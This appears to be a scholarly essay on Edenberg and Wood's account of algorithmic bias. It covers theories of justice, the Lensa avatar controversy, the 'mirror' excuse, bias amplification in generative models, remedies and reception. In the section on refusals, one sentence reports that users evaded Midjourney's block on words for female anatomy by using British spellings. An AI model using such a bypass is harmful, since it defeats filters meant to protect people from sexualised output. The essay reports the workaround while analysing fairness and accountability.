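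The second algorithm misses one more person in group M than the graders would, which puts it below the accepted standard of care. Sufficientarians and classical liberals object that these patients get less than a decent minimum. Libertarians can object too, because patients legitimately expect the standard of care and a doctor who gives them less deceives them. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, would keep the graders for group M and use the algorithm for everyone else, which would detect 90 and 100. Egalitarians and prioritarians also object, so the algorithm is objectionable under every theory on the list, and critics may call it biased.

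The 90 percent line matters more here than the size of the gap. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that detected 90 percent in one group and 100 percent in another would not count as biased, while one that detected 89 and 90 percent would. The line also depends on what doctors currently achieve. If doctors routinely achieved 97 percent, an algorithm that detected 95 percent in one group could become biased without anyone changing it.

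Muralidharan and colleagues then add structural injustice to the first case. At least 20 percent of diabetics belong to group M, but only 7.3 percent of the patients referred to specialists do. Workplace discrimination has pushed many members into insecure, low-paid jobs where they can't afford time off for screening. Poorer schooling has also left them less aware of why screening matters. Without the algorithm, 73 of every 1,000 patients referred are members and 927 are not. With it, those numbers rise to about 79 and 1,030, so more members see a specialist, but their share of referrals falls to 7.1 percent.

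Even if this outcome is unjust, Edenberg and Wood argue, critics should not call the algorithm biased, because one can reasonably hold that a clinic has no duty to repair the labour market. They compare the clinic to Taylor Swift, who does nothing wrong by selling tickets, although her sales may widen unjust inequalities of race and appearance. Their final definition therefore has three conditions. The algorithm must be less accurate for a group, its use must violate even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody can reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

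### What Edenberg and Wood could reply

Both views condemn clear discrimination. Muralidharan and colleagues consider a lender whose algorithm rejects a black applicant but accepts a white one with the same risk. A libertarian who sees nothing wrong with this would have to show that it neither harms nor disrespects the applicant, or that such harm and disrespect are not wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt anyone can, and are prepared to treat that kind of libertarianism as unreasonable. Rawls's considered convictions lead to much the same result. Other libertarians think discrimination is wrong but that the law should not punish it, and they can still call the algorithm biased.

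The two views disagree about structural injustice. Edenberg and Wood want to describe algorithmic harms in terms of power imbalances, inequality and oppression, so they would presumably count the fall from 7.3 to 7.1 percent as a harm that someone should address. They could also point out that their version of public reason is less strict, since they require reasons that others can recognise and expect people to keep disagreeing about particular laws and policies. Equal care for equal need is such a reason, so a health authority could tell developers to close the gap between 97 and 100 percent even if some libertarians reasonably objected.

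Muralidharan and colleagues would answer that the authority is then imposing its will on the objectors. But their own rule has a drawback, because it gives the decision to whoever holds the least demanding reasonable view. Edenberg and Wood feared that people would use disagreement about justice as an excuse, and under this rule reasonable disagreement becomes a complete defence against a public charge of bias. The rule still allows voluntary action, such as a chief executive deciding that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release.

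The *Bioethics* definition also leaves out representational harm. Under it, an algorithm is biased only if it is less accurate for some group and also violates distributive justice. The caption "female athlete" may be accurate and deprives nobody of a resource, so it could not count as biased even if it were unjust under every theory of justice.

### Shared principles can be wrong

In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Benton (2022) criticises Binns's use of public reason, and the criticism also applies to Edenberg and Wood. Principles that everyone shares can still be discriminatory, and the people who share them may be unable to see it. For example, an auditor who judged lending software by the common assumptions of 1960 might have seen nothing wrong with refusing a married woman a loan in her own name. Congress did not outlaw sex discrimination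 in credit until 1974.

Benton's own example is weaker. A user posts that Allah is the only God and all other gods are false, and a platform's software might remove the post as intolerant. Benton suggests that later generations could see such removals as discrimination. But Rawls allows citizens to believe that theirs is the only true religion, as long as they do not use the state to impose it, so a platform that removed the post would be misapplying liberal principles.

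Benton wants societies to audit their shared norms from generation to generation, but doesn't say how. The auditors would need a moral standard, and they would probably take it from the society they were auditing. Rawls's method offers some help, because it lets people revise their convictions to fit their principles as well as their principles to fit their convictions. Edenberg and Wood describe only the revision of theories to fit convictions. The convictions they rely on, that racial and gender discrimination are wrong, are unlikely to be mistaken. People are more likely to misjudge what counts as discrimination, as they might with Amazon's delivery map.

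Public reason also works only among people who accept liberal values such as freedom of conscience. Benton concludes that it can guide a liberal country or a group of liberal countries, but cannot provide a worldwide standard for algorithms.

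## Accountability for generative AI, and the paper's reception

Edenberg and Wood apply their argument to generative AI, models that produce text or pictures on request. Researchers devised most fairness metrics for systems like COMPAS, which make one kind of prediction for one purpose. An image generator has no fixed task, so its makers can't list in advance which errors to count. A single bad picture may do little harm, but the harm can add up because millions of people use the same few models. Most of the harm is also representational, which error rates don't measure.

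### The magic avatars

The paper's main case is Lensa, a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs. In November 2022 Prisma added "magic avatars", a feature that turned selfies into fantasy portraits for a small fee. According to *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society*, Miltner's (2024) study of how the press covered Lensa, people installed the app more than 13.5 million times and spent over $29 million on it in 12 days.

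The feature ran on Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator from Stability AI. Prisma Labs' *Lensa's Magic Avatars Explained* describes the process. A customer uploaded 10 to 20 photos, and Lensa spent about ten minutes retraining a fresh copy of the model to learn that one face. The copy generated the portraits, and Prisma then deleted it along with the photos. The costumes and poses came from other sources, including the billions of captioned web images used to train Stable Diffusion and the prompts, which Artnet News reports Prisma wrote itself.

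Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* who has Asian heritage, described her results in December 2022. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 had skimpy clothes and sexualised poses, while some of her colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. A white woman on the staff got only a couple of nudes, but a colleague of Chinese heritage got many. This compares only a handful of people, though many other women also reported sexualised avatars.

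Some users complained that the app lightened their skin, anglicised their features or made them thinner. Others got portraits that exaggerated racial features, according to Hyperallergic's *Read This Before You Jump on the Lensa "Magic Avatar" Trend*. But several articles in Miltner's collection describe transgender users who found their avatars affirming, a group that Edenberg and Wood do not mention.

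Prisma told Heikkilä that "sporadic sexualization" happened to people of all genders, and that unfiltered online data had introduced the model to "the existing biases of humankind". It gave a similar answer on its website and added, "Creators acknowledge the possibility of societal biases. So do we." A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that AI was in essence "holding a mirror to our society". Prisma also changed the app to make adult images harder to produce.

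### Where the harm came from

Edenberg and Wood use a framework by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag, who list seven sources of harm in machine learning. Edenberg and Wood think four of these sources could explain the demeaning avatars of Asian women.

| Source | What goes wrong | Possible role in Lensa |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data reflect an unjust world | Sexist and racist beliefs about Asian women shape what people post online |
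| Representation bias | The data portray some groups badly or too rarely | Pornography dominates the training images of Asian women |
| Learning bias | The training method widens gaps between groups | The model may do even worse for Asian women than its data would suggest |
| Evaluation bias | Developers test on the wrong cases | They may have judged the model by its pictures of white men |

The other three are measurement bias, which comes from poor labels or proxies; aggregation bias, which comes from using one model for groups that differ; and deployment bias, which comes from using a system in a way it was not meant for. Deployment bias fits Lensa well, though Edenberg and Wood do not apply these categories to it. Miltner notes that the compilers of Stable Diffusion's training set had warned against using it in finished industrial products. A Stability AI spokesperson also told Heikkilä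 that the original model came with a safety filter that would have removed pictures like hers, and that Lensa did not appear to have used it.

Another of Heikkilä's tests suggests that much depended on the app itself. When she set her gender to male in Lensa, she still got some nudes, but she also got realistic portraits in ordinary clothes, several of them in a white coat like a doctor's or a chef's. Her face and the underlying model were the same, so the difference came from the setting and, presumably, the prompts Prisma attached to it. The test can't separate the effect of Prisma's wording from the effect of what the model already associated with men and women. Still, Prisma could have run the same comparison before the launch and rewritten the prompts.

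Each diagnosis suggests a different fix, such as rebalancing the data, testing on more kinds of faces or switching on a filter, but doesn't establish who should have made it. Stinson separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it, while Prisma's reply conflates the two. Even if the bias was entirely in the data, Prisma chose to sell a product built on those data.

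### Three ways to deflect accountability

Edenberg and Wood warn that disambiguating bias can itself help a company deflect accountability by describing a harm in a way that shifts responsibility away from those who built or deployed the system. They refer to a "third core danger" without clearly numbering the second, so readers have to reconstruct the list. The most natural reconstruction comes from their discussion of Lensa: blaming society's existing prejudice, treating technology as a neutral mirror, and offering only a choice between biased algorithms and biased humans. A reader could instead count the neutral definition of "bias" as the first danger and combine the first two items on this list into the second.

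A company that blames existing prejudice presents a fault in its product as an old social problem that nobody expects the company to solve. Edenberg and Wood answer that people at these companies decided to train on unfiltered web content and could have foreseen the result. Earlier reports support them. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues reported finding pornography and racist slurs in a similar dataset. In September 2022, two months before the avatars appeared, Heikkilä reported that searching Stable Diffusion's training data for "Asian" brought up almost nothing but porn.

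Some of the medical AI experts interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* made the same excuse. These experts, mainly developers and entrepreneurs, agreed that bias was a problem but called it unintentional, and concluded that they had no duty to fix it. One developer admitted to using biased datasets and explained that "we're using the data we can get".

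Miltner offers some evidence that the excuse spreads. Of 135 English-language press articles on Lensa, 63 discussed biased content, and Miltner found that the coverage blamed the model and its training data almost exclusively. The articles criticised the pictures harshly but treated them as unavoidable, and the usual advice to people who disliked their avatars was to stop using the app. Only one article, an opinion piece by the artist Molly Crabapple, proposed deleting such datasets and rebuilding them from volunteered work. Some coverage did point to human choices. Heikkilä, for example, quoted Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, who pointed out that "someone has to choose the training data". Miltner studied what journalists wrote, so the study cannot show that readers accepted the excuse or that it protected Prisma, which did change its app.

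The mirror excuse goes further, because it denies that the technology adds anything. Edenberg and Wood reply that technology also shapes what people can imagine and do. They mention anecdotal reports of patients asking plastic surgeons to make them look like their avatars. They also accuse innovators of inconsistency for celebrating technology's power to change the world until press coverage turns bad. Phillips-Brown makes a related criticism of Google and Facebook, calling their appeal to neutrality a "faulty shield".

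The last danger is the claim that we must choose between an imperfect algorithm and the people it would replace, who may be worse. Edenberg and Wood accept that algorithms sometimes reduce racial and gender disparities, but they object that the comparison leaves out better algorithms. Suppose loan officers wrongly reject 20 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from a minority, and a bank's software rejects 12. The software is an improvement, but if its developers could easily have reduced that to 6, the officers' worse record does not excuse the developers. The point applies to lending and sentencing more than to Lensa, since few of its customers were choosing between the app and a human artist.

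### How far a model mirrors its data

Several steps lie between society and a picture on a customer's phone, and each can distort the result. The first is the web, where people post and copy pornography far out of proportion to its place in ordinary life, so a dataset in which the label "Asian" is mostly attached to pornography misrepresents Asian people. Copying matters because a model learns an association more strongly the more often it appears in the training data. Heikkilä reports that Stability AI removed frequently repeated images for the second version of Stable Diffusion, so developers had some control over this step.

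*Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining (2020)* measured the effect of the next step, training, on StyleGAN2, a program that generates faces. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones. Attributes that were unbalanced in the training photos were consistently more unbalanced in the output, and the imbalance was much more severe for combinations of attributes.

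One cause can be mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps producing a few kinds of picture and neglects the rest. If one in five training faces wore glasses, a collapsed model might put glasses on one in twenty, or on none. In *Generative bias*, Huang and Huang (2025) argue that GANs can also produce biases that do not merely reflect or amplify human bias in the data, because machines learn in a way that differs from a human point of view. They say such biases are hard to anticipate or interpret and can demean minorities on a massive scale.

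These findings refute the general claim that a generative model can only reflect the world. They don't show what happened in Lensa, because Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which, unlike a GAN, makes a picture by removing random noise step by step. Zhang, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues write in *Bias Analysis for Unconditional Image Generative Models* that the origin of biases in image generation remains unclear. Nobody has shown how much of the sexualisation in Heikkilä's avatars came from the data and how much from training, the prompts or the missing filter.

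Edenberg and Wood accept part of the mirror claim. They write that pornographic output underscores how common misogynistic images are on the web, and that it can draw attention to misogyny in society. But if models exaggerate what they learn, their output is an unreliable measure of what is online. Searching the dataset, as Birhane and Heikkilä did, would be better. The case against Prisma doesn't depend on whether models exaggerate, since a company that knowingly sells a faithful copy of harmful material is still responsible for selling it.

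### Refusals and three remedies

Companies often respond to complaints by making their systems refuse certain requests. Midjourney, another image generator, blocked words for female anatomy, but users could get around the block with British spellings. Edenberg and Wood call refusals useful but incomplete and backward-looking, because developers patch bad outputs one at a time while the associations stay in the model. Refusals can also cause harm if a model learns to link a marginalised group with forbidden content. Similarly, if developers of photo-captioning software delete the word "hijab" as too sensitive, the software may describe women who wear one wrongly or leave them out.

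A filter would still have helped Heikkilä by removing the nudes, but it would not have produced images of her as an astronaut. For that, developers would have to change what the model produces when nobody asks for anything sexual. Edenberg and Wood want this kind of forward-looking design, and they discuss three ways to achieve it.

**Participatory design** involves the people a system may harm in its development. In one study, focus groups of people with disabilities examined a language model's output. Little of it was blatantly offensive, but the participants noticed recurring themes, including passivity, sadness and a wish to be "fixed". Developers without disabilities might well have missed these. Edenberg and Wood think that talking to marginalised groups would also have alerted Lensa's makers to problems. It probably would have, but the makers could also have read the published warnings.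 Consultation is more useful to a company that doesn't know about a problem than to one that has little reason to act on it.

**Auditing** means testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards. Edenberg and Wood want ordinary users from different cultures to take part, because these users notice harms that design teams overlook. Even a very small audit might have revealed Lensa's problem. If 30 percent of a tester's avatars are sexualised, as Heikkilä's were, and each picture is independent of the others, the chance that none of the first ten is sexualised is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Subtler harms need better measures, and Edenberg and Wood call for research on metrics for stereotyping. This is in slight tension with their attack on normative reduction, but they object to letting a metric replace the moral question, and a metric can also be used to flag possible harms.

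**Approval before release** would follow the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Developers would have to prove safety, efficacy and "adherence to justice" to a regulator, with stricter standards for systems that have high stakes or reach many people. A drug trial measures a stated effect on a stated disease. A regulator could test a sentencing tool in roughly the same way, but an image generator has no comparable list of uses. It is also unclear who would have applied for approval of the avatars. Stability AI released the base model to everyone, Prisma wrote the prompts, and each customer got a separate, short-lived copy of the model. The regulator could have approved Prisma's procedure, but not every model it produced.

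Auditors and regulators also need a standard of justice to apply. Edenberg and Wood would defend one with public reason, but they don't say who should write it.

### Gemini and the more just future

Edenberg and Wood write that developers should build algorithms that "do not reflect the world as it is" but begin to reflect the ideals of a more just future. Google's Gemini shows what can go wrong. In February 2024, its image generator produced historically inaccurate Vikings and Founding Fathers, the sort of images the White House later complained about, and Google took it offline that month. Miltner cites the decision as proof that a company can withdraw a harmful system, an option the coverage of Lensa had hardly considered.

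Taken literally, Edenberg and Wood's advice would permit Gemini's pictures. But they also distinguish between understanding the world as it is and improving it, which suggests a better answer. Someone who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers usually wants to know what they looked like, so showing a more diverse group misinforms that person without making the past any fairer. A developer can vary the race and sex of the people shown in response to a request for "a firefighter" without misleading anyone, because the request isn't about a particular person. Edenberg and Wood give no rule for telling such requests apart, and many fall in between. A picture of "a typical chief executive", for example, could reflect what most chief executives look like now or suggest that anyone could hold the job.

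In some cases accuracy and justice call for the same correction. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, found that AI-generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed almost exclusively white men, mostly older ones. Many women and people of other races work in these fields, so a developer could justify fixing the portraits on grounds of accuracy alone. In an experiment with 495 people, Messingschlager and Appel also tested whether viewers judge a picture differently if they think AI made it. Participants saw less bias in pictures of college students when they thought the pictures were AI-generated. This wasn't true of pictures of older people, which provoked more moral outrage when participants thought AI had made them.

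The White House's July 2025 order on "woke AI" covers only what federal agencies buy, not what companies may release. But it shows a problem with FDA-style approval of AI, because a regulator testing for "adherence to justice" would apply its government's idea of justice. Under the present administration, such a regulator might well reject a model because its developers had followed Edenberg and Wood's advice.

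### Reception

By April 2026, the paper had 21 citations in Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly works. That count includes passing mentions, so it does not show how many authors have engaged with the argument. Some of the closest later work, including that of Muralidharan and colleagues, does not draw on the paper. Miltner criticises the mirror excuse at length but does not mention Edenberg and Wood.

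Waters and Honenberger do not cite the paper either, although *AI biases as asymmetries* warns of a very similar danger. They write that as more people accept that some bias is useful, others may ignore warnings about harmful bias on the ground that bias is "inevitable and often good". They propose asking whether each bias is inaccurate, unfair or improper. By that test, Prisma would have had to do more than say that all models have biases, and explain why its male avatars got space suits while its female ones got, in Heikkilä's description, "cosmic G-strings and fairy wings".
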